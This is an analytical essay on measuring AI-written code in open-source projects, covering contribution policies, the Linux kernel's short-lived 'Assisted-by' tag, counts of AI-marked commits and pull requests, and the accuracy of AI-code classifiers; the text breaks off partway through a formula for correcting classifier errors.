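Among the 281 policies, 14.9% forbade AI in code and 83.3% permitted or encouraged it. Bans are therefore less common than they may seem from the news. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, describes most open-source projects as having banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. That description is partly right, because about two-thirds of the policies required a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code.

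Hora and Robbes's earlier study of 118 policies from 1,000 repositories gave a higher figure, finding that 22% discouraged AI use. That category is broader than a ban, and it included the social network Mastodon because its policy did "not encourage" AI-assisted contributions. The fall from 22% to 14.9% therefore doesn't show that projects grew more tolerant. The earlier study also used a broad definition of required disclosure, which it put at 51%. It included Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, whose policy only encourages disclosure.

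Yang and colleagues classified 14 of 67 projects, or 20.9%, as mainly prohibitionist. They found 37 of the 67 by screening the 800 most-starred repositories and the other 30 by following links between policies. They were not trying to estimate how common bans are, and their study is more useful for understanding why projects ban AI. Most projects that do so share QEMU's doubts about the origin and licence of AI-generated code. NetBSD, an operating system, presumes that code from a language model is "tainted" and accepts it only with prior written approval from its core team.

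Projects that require disclosure usually use it to decide how carefully to review a change. Spec Kit, a GitHub project for planning software with AI, warns contributors that without disclosure its maintainers can't easily judge how much scrutiny to apply. A note in the pull request is enough for this, and nobody needs it after the merge. But a project worried about copyright may have to find every affected line years later, so it needs a permanent mark in the commit.

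Some maintainers see no reason to treat AI differently from other tools. Maintainers of the ClickHouse database compare it to a code editor or a keyboard. The maintainers of goose, an AI agent, tell contributors that "it would be odd" not to have used one. Such projects may contain a lot of unmarked AI work, even though everyone involved would readily admit to it.

### The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" tag

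The Linux kernel adopted a rule that asked for a mark in every AI-assisted commit, and within months its maintainers decided to drop it.

The debate over the rule grew out of a kernel patch that didn't disclose the use of AI. In June 2025 Sasha Levin, the developer behind AUTOSEL, told a conference that a language model had written the patch, which appeared under Levin's name in version 6.15. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports that this surprised some developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch. Someone later found an error in the patch. This is probably the undisclosed change that Korshakov's essay uses as its worst example. If so, the submitter was one of the kernel's best-known maintainers rather than a stranger using an agent.

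David Alan Gilbert then proposed a "Generated-by" tag for all machine-made patches, including those from language models and from fixed-rule tools such as Coccinelle, which rewrites code that matches a pattern. A count of that tag would have mixed two very different kinds of automation. Levin preferred "Co-developed-by", a tag that already existed for human colleagues. The eventual name, "Assisted-by", came up in the same discussion.

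Developers disagreed about whether the information belonged in the permanent history. Jakub Kicinski thought it mattered only during review and after that would be free advertising for the tools. Kees Cook at first wanted to keep it out of the tags, but changed his mind because a tag would help the project find every patch from a particular tool if it ever had to. Steve Rostedt hoped to find patterns in the bugs that a tool introduced. Mark Brown expected people to use AI without disclosing it whatever the project decided, and saw this as a reason to encourage openness rather than give up.

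At their annual summit in December 2025, Linux kernel maintainers agreed that people must answer for their patches, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin offered to document this policy but didn't commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. In the draft, Levin's *[PATCH v2] docs*, contributors were asked to add a tag with the agent's name and the model version, such as "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". The document became part of the kernel with version 7.0 in April 2026.

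At first, contributors who used the new tag as documented got a warning from checkpatch, the kernel's program for finding mistakes in patches. Van Assche (2026) pointed out the problem in March, and developers later updated checkpatch to handle the tag.

#### The argument of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, who maintains some of the kernel's file-system code, proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner objected that the kernel's history had begun to advertise AI companies. Brauner thought the project should stop asking for disclosure altogether, because he considered it useless and said most people outside the core group didn't bother.

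Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for the news site LWN, replied the same day. Corbet (2026) recalled that naming the model was meant to help the project find commits that might be affected if a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or if a model turned out to introduce a certain type of security flaw. He couldn't say whether it would ever be useful for either purpose, and agreed that people were widely ignoring the rule. He thought the project should either enforce it seriously or drop it.

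Corbet also reported that the tag appeared on 706 commits, or about 5% of the total, in 7.2-rc1, the first test version of the next release. Corbet offered this as evidence that some people were complying and asked others what they thought the real level of AI use was.

Vlastimil Babka, another kernel developer, thought enforcement was impossible because a contributor could deny having used a model, and even a patch with many signs of AI offers "no definite proof". Babka suspected that this had already happened in the kernel's memory-management part. Reviewers could then act only against people who had been honest about using AI, "so obviously they won't" disclose it. Babka preferred to give maintainers more freedom to set aside whatever looked like poor AI work, without using tags.

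Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement the next day, partly because too few people followed it for the data to mean much. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, asked him not to. Kroah-Hartman said the tag was useful for many patches, and the lack of proof didn't trouble him. If a patch looked suspicious, he could ask about it, and anyone who lied would bear the responsibility. The two maintainers disagreed largely because they wanted the tags for different things. Kroah-Hartman could use a tag on the patch in front of him even if half the other patches lacked one, but that many missing tags would make statistics about the whole kernel unreliable.

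The compromise was Brauner's shorter tag, which Corbet circulated on 22 July with a note about the maintainer who had been stripping the longer one. Contributors no longer had to name a model, but the project gave up most of its ability to trace a particular model's output. Both reasons Corbet recalled had been about that kind of tracing.

#### The decision to drop the tag

In early September Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still has the final say over it, blamed AI for the unusual size of a test version, 7.3-rc2. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a tag for AI work that could show whether he was right, and that nobody had checked it. A large jump in tagged commits would have supported Torvalds, but a small one would have proved little because so many people were leaving the tag out.

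On 8 October 2026 the Linux maintainers met in Prague and decided to stop requiring the tag, and Levin, who had written the rule, sent the patch to remove it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the tag was on about 10% (roughly 1,850) of the 18,533 non-merge commits in version 7.3 up to its seventh test version. That is twice the share Corbet had found three months earlier. AI use may have grown, or the shorter tag may have put fewer people off, and the count can't show which.

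Levin argued for removing the tag because it didn't let maintainers tell whether AI had been involved. Many contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others deliberately left the tag out. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal too. Laurent Pinchart objected that the project still needed to make its expectations clear, even if some people ignored them.

Torvalds answered by ridiculing rules against particular tools, although Pinchart's point was about setting expectations. In his view, developers need to understand their code, and it doesn't matter how they wrote it. That same week he posted ten patches that Claude Code had written under his direction, together with the tests and the first version of the documentation. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), reviewers found a race condition in the series, a fault that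 appears only when two operations happen at an unlucky moment. Torvalds had been open about using AI, and the reviewers caught the fault before the code went in. Levin's earlier patch went in without any disclosure of AI use, and reviewers hadn't caught its fault.

The decision was less complete than Slashdot's headline suggests. By 16 October nobody had merged the removal, and the kernel's separate guidance on generated content was to stay. The maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. They would like contributors to explain this in the *cover letter*, the email that introduces a group of patches, according to an LWN report that LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes.

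LPAR, a blog whose author strongly opposes the change, predicts that when serious defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code caused them. The author also fears for the kernel's licence, the GPL, which requires companies that distribute modified versions to share their changes. The US Copyright Office expects applicants to identify the AI-generated parts of a work, and the author argues that a project unable to do this couldn't enforce the licence. This probably overstates the risk, because the Office's guidance also lets people claim copyright in their own contributions, and people wrote most of the kernel before language models existed. The argument is stronger for new code of uncertain origin, and the author concedes that the courts haven't settled the matter.

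The move to cover letters helps reviewers, who read them before deciding on a patch, but it makes AI use harder to count afterwards. The emails will remain in the kernel's public mailing list archives, but a cover letter is not normally part of the commits it introduces, and a patch sent alone often doesn't have one. To repeat Corbet's count for a future version, a researcher would have to match thousands of commits to the emails that delivered them, then work out from ordinary prose what each contributor had used AI for.

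## How much marked AI work there is

In March 2026, about one in twenty public commits on GitHub carried a mark of AI work. The share was about the same in the repositories behind the most widely used software packages, but under 1% in a small sample of critical projects selected with a preference for those written in C. Figures for pull requests and whole projects are much higher, from about 18% to more than 40%. These figures have different denominators, and each depends on which marks the researchers searched for.

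### Commits in all public code

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, searched GitHub for commits credited to an AI tool and found 16.46 million in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code accounted for 87% of them. The figure is a count, not a share of all commits, so part of the increase may reflect GitHub's overall growth. It may also include some commits twice, because they match the marks of two tools or because somebody keeps a copy of the repository elsewhere on GitHub.

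*damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (AI Focus, 2026) reports total public commits for two earlier weeks. In the week of 29 September 2025, Claude Code accounted for 180,000 of 27.7 million public commits, or 0.7%. In the week of 16 March 2026, it accounted for 2.6 million of 57.8 million, or 4.5%. All AI tools together accounted for about 5% that week.

Claude Code's marked commits make up only about 8% of the growth between those two weeks. Unmarked commits also roughly doubled, which could reflect a lot of unmarked AI work, though new users and ordinary bots add commits too. Malo and colleagues report that GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice the quarterly average for 2023 and 2024.

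The number of marked commits can also rise because a tool starts signing them, even if its use doesn't grow. According to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), the code editor Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026, then about a million a month through the spring. Many of its users had presumably been working with its agents before February.

### What each search method finds

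In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) measured how much the choice of marks matters. They searched for bot accounts, configuration files, lines in commit messages and suffixes on authors' names in World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million repositories from GitHub, GitLab and other sites.

A search of the archive's October 2025 snapshot found 850,157 Claude Code commits. Only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%, had Claude's email address in the author field, which is where researchers usually look for bots. The rest named Claude only in the commit message. Searching for bot accounts alone would have ranked Claude Code fifth among agents instead of second. GitHub's Copilot agent ranked first with 1,127,201 commits, more than twice as many as Dependabot.

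Khosravani and Mockus checked samples of the commits by hand to see how many were genuine. All of the sampled bot-account commits were. Of the sampled matches in commit messages, 75% were genuine in the October 2025 snapshot and 90.5% in the April 2026 snapshot. For name suffixes, the figures were 78.9% and 86.8%. These percentages pool several agents, so they don't give an error rate for Claude Code. But even if a quarter of the 850,157 commits were false matches, the bot-account search would still have found fewer than one in twenty of the rest.

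Some searches matched the wrong commits. One pattern for Claude picked up people named Claude, and none of the eight commits sampled from the earlier snapshot was the agent's work. A broad search for "codex" matched commits that only referred to a repository or a data field with that name. Searches can also miss commits, and those errors can be far larger. The first search for Replit, a service that builds apps from a description, matched four commits in the October 2025 snapshot because it left out a line that Replit adds to its commit messages. With that line included, the search matched 312,705.

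Khosravani and Mockus also tried to separate commits that an agent produced from commits in which it only helped. Of 146 genuine matches in commit messages, they classified 139 as produced by an agent and seven as assisted by one. But the first category includes commits that an agent only formatted, so the sample doesn't show that agents wrote 95% of the code in marked commits.

The census is more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating the total amount of AI work. It includes 886,122 Claude Code commits for the five months from December 2025 to April 2026, whereas AI Focus reports almost three times as many for a single week in March. World of Code was missing some of the most recent commits, and Khosravani and Mockus removed copied repositories before counting, but neither seems enough to explain such a large gap.

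They also report AI's share of commits, excluding those by ordinary bots, in the 315,426 projects that had at least one AI-marked commit in those five months. That share rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. Including projects without a marked commit would lower both figures.

### Commits and pull requests reveal different agents

Some researchers count pull requests instead of commits. Khosravani and Mockus compared their census with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025.

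| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Marked commits in World of Code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot (GitHub) | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin (Cognition) | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The commit counts run a few months later than AIDev, but that can't explain differences this large. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the differences to how each agent delivers its work. Codex and Cursor run as cloud services that open a pull request, and squash merges then erase their marks from the project's history. Claude Code marks the commits themselves, and it often isn't named in any pull request.

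A gap remained even when both counts covered the same months. AIDev still missed 79% of the repositories with marked Claude Code commits, and the commit search found only 37 of the 84,704 repositories in which AIDev had found Codex. Adding the two counts would include more agents but count some work twice, because a pull request from Devin may contain several of Devin's marked commits.

Whether we count pull requests or commits also affects what agents seem to be doing. Devin leaves many marks in both, so we can compare the two within one tool. Among those that state what type of change they make, new features account for 45% of Devin's pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes account for 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. Somebody who studied only pull requests might conclude that agents mostly build new things and see little reason to worry about maintenance.

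### The share of projects that use agents

Traces of agents appear in a much larger share of projects than of commits, because a single trace is enough for a project to count. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 128,018 GitHub projects on 21 February 2026. It left out forks (copies of other projects) and required recent activity and at least 10 stars, 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, which excludes the great majority of GitHub projects.

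The study found agent configuration files, or instructions to keep such files out of the repository, in 15,467 projects, or 12.08% of the sample. Another 12,951 projects had no such files but did have marked commits or pull requests. Together, the two groups make up 22.20% of the sample.

Robbes and colleagues then estimated how many adopters they had missed. Of the projects with signs of agent files, only 61.03% also had marked commits. If marks are equally common among adopters without files, then the 12,951 projects they found there are 61.03% of the true number:

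12,951 / 0.6103 ≈ 21,220

Adding the 15,467 projects with agent files gives 36,687, or 28.66% of the sample. This calculation assumes that people who keep agent files out of a project are no more likely than others to leave marks off their commits. Someone who wants to hide an agent would probably do both, and if so, the true share is higher. Robbes and colleagues call the estimate very rough.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), put adoption at 15 to 19% in mid-October 2025. By the end of May 2026, the team's estimate was 31.63 to 38.23%.

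Adoption in this sense is a weak indicator of how much of a project's work AI does. Among the projects with visible agent files, 34.6% had no marked commits, while 18.8% had marks on more than a fifth of their commits since adoption.

Older projects were much less likely to have adopted agents. Robbes and colleagues found signs of agent files in 26.37% of the youngest tenth of projects, which were at most about a year old, and in 7.96% of the oldest tenth, which were more than a decade old. Among newly created projects, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents "already ubiquitous", and agents had done almost all the work on a large proportion of the projects in its sample. Many critical libraries are old, so they probably contain less AI work. But some critical projects are very large, and projects with many contributors were more likely than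 average to have agent files (17.88% in the top tenth).

### The share of pull requests

The highest figure comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's report on activity across its site. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), an AI agent wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests in September 2026, or 110 million, up from 17% in March. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, writes in the headline that agents "start 40% of PRs". The figure counts pull requests that an agent started, including any that a person may have heavily rewritten or a maintainer may have rejected.

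Amplifying's figures for public pull requests are lower. In its latest sample, taken on 29 November, 17.8% of 1,990 new pull requests had an agent's mark, nearly all of them Claude Code's. Bots that update libraries had opened another 7.4%. For October, however, it reports that 30.1% of public pull requests in 32 programming languages had an agent's mark. The difference is too large to be due to chance alone in a sample of that size. The 29th was the Sunday after Thanksgiving, so it may not resemble an ordinary working day, and the October figure excludes repositories that aren't mainly in one of the 32 languages.

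Some of Amplifying's series also look broken. Its weekly count of pull requests from the Copilot agent fell from 45,000 in December 2025 to 170 in late November 2026, and its count for Jules, Google's agent, fell from 13,700 to 9. Both counts had dropped by about 99% or more in four weeks. A changed mark or a failed search is a more likely explanation than almost everyone giving up both tools within a month.

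Amplifying counted about 2.3 million agent-marked public pull requests in the week of 23 November, or roughly 10 million a month. GitHub's figure for September is 11 times that. Unlike outside researchers, GitHub can see private repositories, and it may be able to recognise agents' drafts that have no public mark. If both counts are roughly right, people outside GitHub can't see most of the AI work behind the 40% figure.

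### Marked commits in critical software

All of these totals include a lot of software that hardly anyone depends on. Malo and colleagues describe an extreme case, the Craft suite of 12 programs intended to replace Photoshop, Word and other commercial products. The suite received 11,760 commits in its first 12 days of public history, and at least 61% of them had a line crediting an AI as co-author. Its roadmaps list nine of the programs as alpha versions and the other three as less finished. People downloaded its files about four million times, but its failure would not yet do wide harm.

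*Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, looked at projects that other people already rely on. RedMonk chose five small, five medium and five large projects, grouped by number of contributors. It favoured medium and large projects that many others depend on, and chose small ones by their number of installations on Debian, a widely used version of Linux. It then counted commits that listed an AI agent as author or an AI tool as co-author.

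Only dozens of the roughly 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026 had either mark (under 1%). Two projects supplied 73% of the marked commits, and almost half the projects had none. RedMonk treats this count as a minimum and concludes that AI-written code had not overrun these projects, at least not provably.

The sample is unusual, mostly in ways that RedMonk acknowledges. It favoured projects in C because many of the most critical small projects use that language. It also included only projects that were on GitHub throughout the study period, which excluded the database PostgreSQL, whose GitHub repository is only a mirror, and the compression tool xz, which had moved.

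A wider scan gave a higher figure, finding at least one of four marks of AI work in 4.13% of commits from the first half of 2026. It looked for RedMonk's two marks, "Assisted-by" lines that name an AI tool, and the special formats that some tools use to credit themselves. The scan covered 5,682 GitHub repositories behind packages from 16 collections. All of these packages are listed as critical by ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, because so many others depend on them.

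RedMonk's lower figure could be due to the projects it covered or to its shorter list of marks. Applying both lists to both groups of projects shows how much each contributed. These counts leave out merge commits, which only join two lines of work.

| Projects | Marks searched for | Commits | Marked | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RedMonk's 15 | RedMonk's two | 17,323 | 94 | 0.54% |
| RedMonk's 15 | All four | 17,323 | 182 | 1.05% |
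| Critical packages | RedMonk's two | 308,354 | 11,002 | 3.57% |
| Critical packages | All four | 308,354 | 12,720 | 4.13% |

Searching for four marks instead of two adds about half a percentage point in either group. Switching from one group of projects to the other adds about three points, or roughly 85% of the gap between 0.54% and 4.13%. The package list includes many smaller and newer repositories, and companies run a lot of them. Both groups are critical by some reasonable standard, but one has about four times the marked share of the other under the same search.

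For a single project, the count can still depend heavily on which marks are included. In go-git, a Go library for working with Git repositories, 269 of 731 commits over a year had some AI mark, but RedMonk's rules would have found 12.

A careless count could also have been too high. Some "Assisted-by" lines name people, such as curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, so the scan accepted only those that name an AI tool or model. The critical list includes a nine-year-old utility named "base", whose old GitHub address now leads to the code of an unrelated blockchain named Base. Following that link would have credited the utility with 3,135 commits and 273 AI marks.

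#### The rise and the plateau

In the year to 29 July 2026, 17,279 (2.93%) of 589,798 commits to the critical packages had a mark. For comparison, the Craft suite collected about 7,000 in its first 12 days.

The monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, close to what Corbet found in the Linux kernel that month. Almost all of the increase came by March, after which the share stayed between about 4.6% and 5.3%. GitHub's figure for pull requests that began with an agent more than doubled between March and September. People working on critical projects may have reached a level of AI use they were comfortable with, at least for a while, or AI use may have kept growing while contributors left out more of the marks.

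The earlier jump probably reflects more people using Claude Code, since Anthropic released two new models in February. Claude Code's co-author lines rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, and the number of repositories with them rose from 39 to 190. Over the same months, Cursor's lines rose from 1 to 48 and Copilot's from 1 to 2. If programmers had just become more willing to disclose AI use, Copilot's lines should have increased by more than that.

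Configuration files suggest that critical software has adopted coding agents less than other software, though the size of the gap depends on whether inactive repositories are counted. In July 2026, 353 of the 5,682 critical repositories (6.21%) contained instructions for coding agents. In February, Robbes and colleagues had found such files in 10.05% of their projects. Their sample included only active projects, however, while more than 2,000 of the critical repositories had no commits in the past year. If nearly all 353 are active, the share among active critical repositories is also about 10%. Critical projects would then be some months behind other established projects, where adoption had grown since February.

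About a third of the 353 repositories (125) had no marked commit during the year. The broader studies found similar shares, with 39% of projects with signs of agent files in Robbes and colleagues' study and 36% of projects with files for Claude in Khosravani and Mockus's. Some of these projects may have added a file and never used it. In others, agents probably do work that leaves no trace in the commits.

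### Commits that agents make under their own names

The share of commits whose recorded author is an agent seems to be the closest measure of autonomous loops in these counts. In the critical repositories, that share was 0.40% in August 2025, peaked at 1.33%, and was 0.41% in July 2026. Nearly all the growth in marked AI work came from commits by people who credited an AI, whose share rose from 0.08% to 4.92%.

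Copilot's agent made almost all the agent-authored commits, and projects tended to use it in short bursts. isort, a tool that tidies up Python files, had 49 of these commits in March and none afterwards. One of Microsoft's repositories for its Azure cloud service had 275 in February and 28 in March. Across all the critical repositories, Copilot's agent made 745 commits in March and 208 in July.

Loops could still be common in critical software, and their use could be growing. Suppose a programmer leaves Claude Code running in a loop overnight and uploads 40 commits in the morning. All 40 list the programmer as author and Claude as co-author, just as they would if the programmer had asked Claude for small fixes and read each one carefully. If the programmer has switched off the co-author line, all 40 are counted as human work.

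An agent's account doesn't prove that there was a loop either, because a maintainer may have given Copilot's agent a single task and read the result. The share of loops could therefore be higher or lower than 0.41%, which measures whose account an agent used. To find loops, a researcher would need a record of what started each run and what caused it to continue, which none of these marks provides.

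### A few projects and people supply most of the marks

The 5% share of commits with an AI mark comes from a minority of critical repositories. Of the 3,533 with any commits in the year to July 2026, only 687 had a marked one, so the median repository had none. Ten repositories accounted for 40.8% of all the marks, and a hundred for 84.9%. Among repositories active each month, the share with at least one marked commit rose from 2.4% in August 2025 to 15.4% in July 2026.

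A single company can account for most of the marked commits in a package collection. In NuGet, the collection for Microsoft's software-building platform .NET, 6.84% of commits had marks, the highest share among the nine collections with at least 30,000 commits in the year. Repositories under Microsoft's accounts supplied 2,716 of NuGet's 2,842 marked commits. Without those repositories, NuGet's share falls to 0.88%, lower than that of any of the other eight.

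Microsoft has less influence on the whole scan, where leaving out those repositories would lower the year's share from 2.93% to about 2.6%. But an agent authored 2,634 of their marked commits, more than half of all the agent-authored commits in the scan. The peak and fall described above may largely reflect how some Microsoft teams tried out Copilot's agent, a product of a Microsoft subsidiary.

One person can account for most of a project's marked AI work. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) measured disclosure in 11 projects for programming quantum computers and eight other scientific projects in Python. In one project, half of the commits between January and September 2026 disclosed AI use. One maintainer had made 1,107 of the project's 1,145 disclosing commits. If that person had changed one setting, the project would have looked almost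 entirely human-written, even if everyone had worked in the same way.

Disclosure was rare in most of the other projects. The median quantum project disclosed AI use in 0.57% of its commits and 0.43% of its pull requests. For the other scientific projects, the medians were 1.54% and 4.56%. The tenfold difference in pull requests may be largely because all eight of the other scientific projects use a form that asks contributors to declare AI use, while only three of the quantum projects do. Li and colleagues removed the wording of these forms before counting so that they wouldn't mistake a request for disclosure for a disclosure.

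They also surveyed people who work with quantum software. By late October 2026, 715 of the 917 who had answered the question on AI (78%) reported using it for quantum tasks. Those tasks include reading research papers as well as writing code, and people who use AI may have been more willing to answer. Even so, reported use was far more common than disclosure. The median quantum project disclosed AI use in fewer than one pull request in 200.

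## Whether unmarked AI work can be estimated

The third premise of the argument is that nobody can reliably identify unmarked AI work, or estimate how much of it there is, by other means. To turn a count of marks into a true total, a researcher needs the *disclosure rate*, which is the share of AI work that carries a mark:

true AI share = marked share ÷ disclosure rate

In July 2026, 5% of commits to the Linux kernel had an AI mark. The true share of commits made with AI is 5% if people marked all their AI work, 10% if they marked half of it, and 50% if they marked a tenth. The count alone rules out only a disclosure rate below 5%, which would put the true share above 100%.

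A rise in marked AI work is just as hard to interpret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the traceable AI share of merged pull requests, averaged over roughly a thousand repositories, was 8.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 16.4% in the second. If the disclosure rate stayed the same, AI's true share nearly doubled in three months. But the figures would be the same if the true share stayed at 20% and the disclosure rate rose from 44% to 82%. Both probably rose, since Cursor began signing large numbers of commits during those months.

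The marks also have to be accurate, and some kinds often aren't. Besides the traces in commits and pull requests, programmers sometimes leave comments in the code, such as "generated by ChatGPT". *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports finding 82,413 files with such comments and treats this as a conservative estimate of AI use, because many people who use AI never say so in the code. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, ran a longer search of the same kind and kept only 19,816 of 44,616 files, mostly because the other comments mentioned a model for some other reason. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, discarded 173 false matches while collecting 500 genuine comments.

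Researchers can find errors like these by reading a sample of the matches, but they can't find the disclosure rate that way because the matches don't include unmarked work.

### Guessing who wrote the code

A classifier looks for signs of AI in the code itself, so it doesn't depend on disclosure. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, used one to estimate how many of the Python functions on GitHub came from AI. A function is a named block of code that does one job.

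To train a classifier, researchers need code whose authorship they already know. Daniotti and colleagues collected about 4,000 human-written functions, some from later sets of test problems and the rest from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. One language model described each function in English, including its input and output, and a second wrote a matching function from the description alone. Each human function then had an AI counterpart that did the same job, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting differences in the problems people and models work on. Earlier researchers had used a single model for both steps, which made the AI version resemble the original too closely.

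The classifier reached an *AUC* of 0.964 on examples that Daniotti and colleagues had kept out of its training. This means that, given one human-written and one AI-written function picked at random, it scores the AI-written one higher about 96% of the time.

They ran it on 31 million functions from 2019 to 2024 and corrected the results for the classifier's error rates. They estimated that by the end of 2024 AI was writing 30.1% of the Python functions from US contributors, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. The US estimate started at about zero in 2020 and jumped after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which a gradual change in human programming style wouldn't explain.

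Marks would have revealed very little of this work. Khosravani and Mockus report that Claude Code's own account launched in March 2025, several months after the period that Daniotti and colleagues studied.

But the 30.1% figure is a poor guide to maintenance. Daniotti and colleagues included a function only if a commit had changed more than 80% of its lines, so they measured AI's share of new or almost completely rewritten functions. A two-line bug fix in a long function would not have counted. The figure is also out of date, because the AI examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and the data end before coding agents became common. Nobody appears to have published a similarly broad classifier estimate for 2026.

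In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a classifier to code from as late as October 2025, but in only eight repositories. The classifier, DetectCodeGPT, uses a language model to measure how predictable a piece of code is, then inserts random spaces and line breaks and measures again. AI-written code tends to lose more of its predictability than human-written code does.

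In go-github, a Google library for working with GitHub, DetectCodeGPT flagged 82% of the code as AI-written in October 2021 and 70% in October 2025. AI can't have written 82% of the project by 2021, when Copilot had only just appeared. Ji and colleagues say the early figures are not evidence of AI use, and suggest repetitive code as one possible cause. That would fit go-github, where 62% of the flagged samples they sorted by type were tests. Tests often repeat similar lines, which makes them predictable whether a person or an AI wrote them.

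### Why classifiers fail on unfamiliar code

A high score such as 0.964 usually comes from testing on code that closely resembles the training examples. The classifier in *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues, 2026) reached an AUC of 0.995 on such code, and its most useful clues included indentation and the proportion of blank lines. Many projects use a program that standardises indentation and spacing, which would change those clues regardless of who wrote the code.

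*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tests how well classifiers work on unfamiliar code. It contains two million examples in nine programming languages, with AI-written code from 77 models. In one test, classifiers trained on solutions to algorithm problems in Python, Java and C++ had to label code in other languages and code written for other purposes, such as research or general-purpose software.

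The scores are *macro-F1* scores, which run from 0 to 1. A classifier gets a high F1 score for a category only if it finds most of the examples in that category and is usually right when it assigns an example to it. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the human and AI categories, so a classifier can't get a high score by doing well on only the more common one.

| Code to label | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---:|
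| Familiar purpose, familiar language | 0.63 |
| Familiar purpose, new language | 0.42 |
| New purpose, familiar language | 0.20 |
| New purpose, new language | 0.21 |

None of the classifiers that Orel and colleagues trained beat random guessing, which scored 0.46 on the full test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model not specially trained for the task, scored 0.62 on a 5% sample when they asked it to reason before answering. Orel and colleagues also found human-written examples that every classifier labelled as AI, but no AI-written examples that every classifier missed. A raw count of AI labels in unfamiliar code is therefore probably more likely to overstate AI work than to understate it.

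Classifiers also struggled with mixed authorship. In another test, they had to separate human code, AI code, AI code designed to look human, and *hybrid* code, which a person had started and a model had completed or rewritten. The best classifier scored 0.62. It identified only 39% of the hybrid examples correctly and labelled 58% as entirely AI-written. Maintenance often means changing a few lines in a file that other people wrote, so a classifier used on a critical project would often have to assess hybrid code.

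Later systems have done better on new languages and purposes. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026), written for a research contest with a similar test, reports macro-F1 scores of 0.996 on familiar code and 0.789 on unfamiliar code. A smaller model from the same paper, trained in much the same way, scored 0.991 and 0.450. Testing only on familiar code would have made the two models look almost equally good.

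Results can also depend on how certain a classifier must be before it labels code as AI-written. In the same contest, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) raised one model's score from 0.48 to 0.70 just by requiring complete certainty (*mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*). Counting AI commits with that model would give very different totals at the two settings.

Short changes contain less evidence for a classifier to use. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, found that their classifier's score on familiar code fell from 0.993 to 0.946 when its input was limited to 64 tokens (words, symbols and parts of words) instead of 512. Orel and colleagues left out examples shorter than six lines, so their results don't cover the one-line and two-line fixes that are common in the history of many mature libraries.

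AI code may be even harder to identify in real projects, because programmers edit what a model gives them. Mao and colleagues compared 36,855 functions and similar pieces of code that comments identified as AI-generated with human-written code from the same projects. The human-written code was usually of similar length and from before the project's first known use of AI. Across 77 measures of size, complexity, style and security, they found many statistically significant differences, but most were small. AI-written files had more comments, and human-written code was about twice as likely to repeat code from other files.

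Mao and colleagues consider it "difficult if not impossible" to separate human and AI code accurately where the two are mixed. Their measurements don't quite prove this, because a classifier can combine many small differences into a stronger signal. They also checked 100 of the functions by hand and found that 13 were not clearly AI-generated. Such errors make the two groups look more alike than they are.

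### Correcting a total for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier that often mislabels individual commits can still give a good estimate of the total, provided that researchers know how often it makes each kind of mistake. Let *π* be the true AI share, *s* the share of AI commits that the classifier flags and *f* the share of human commits that it wrongly flags. The total share it flags, *p*, is then

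*p* = *πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*

and solving for the true share gives

*π* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

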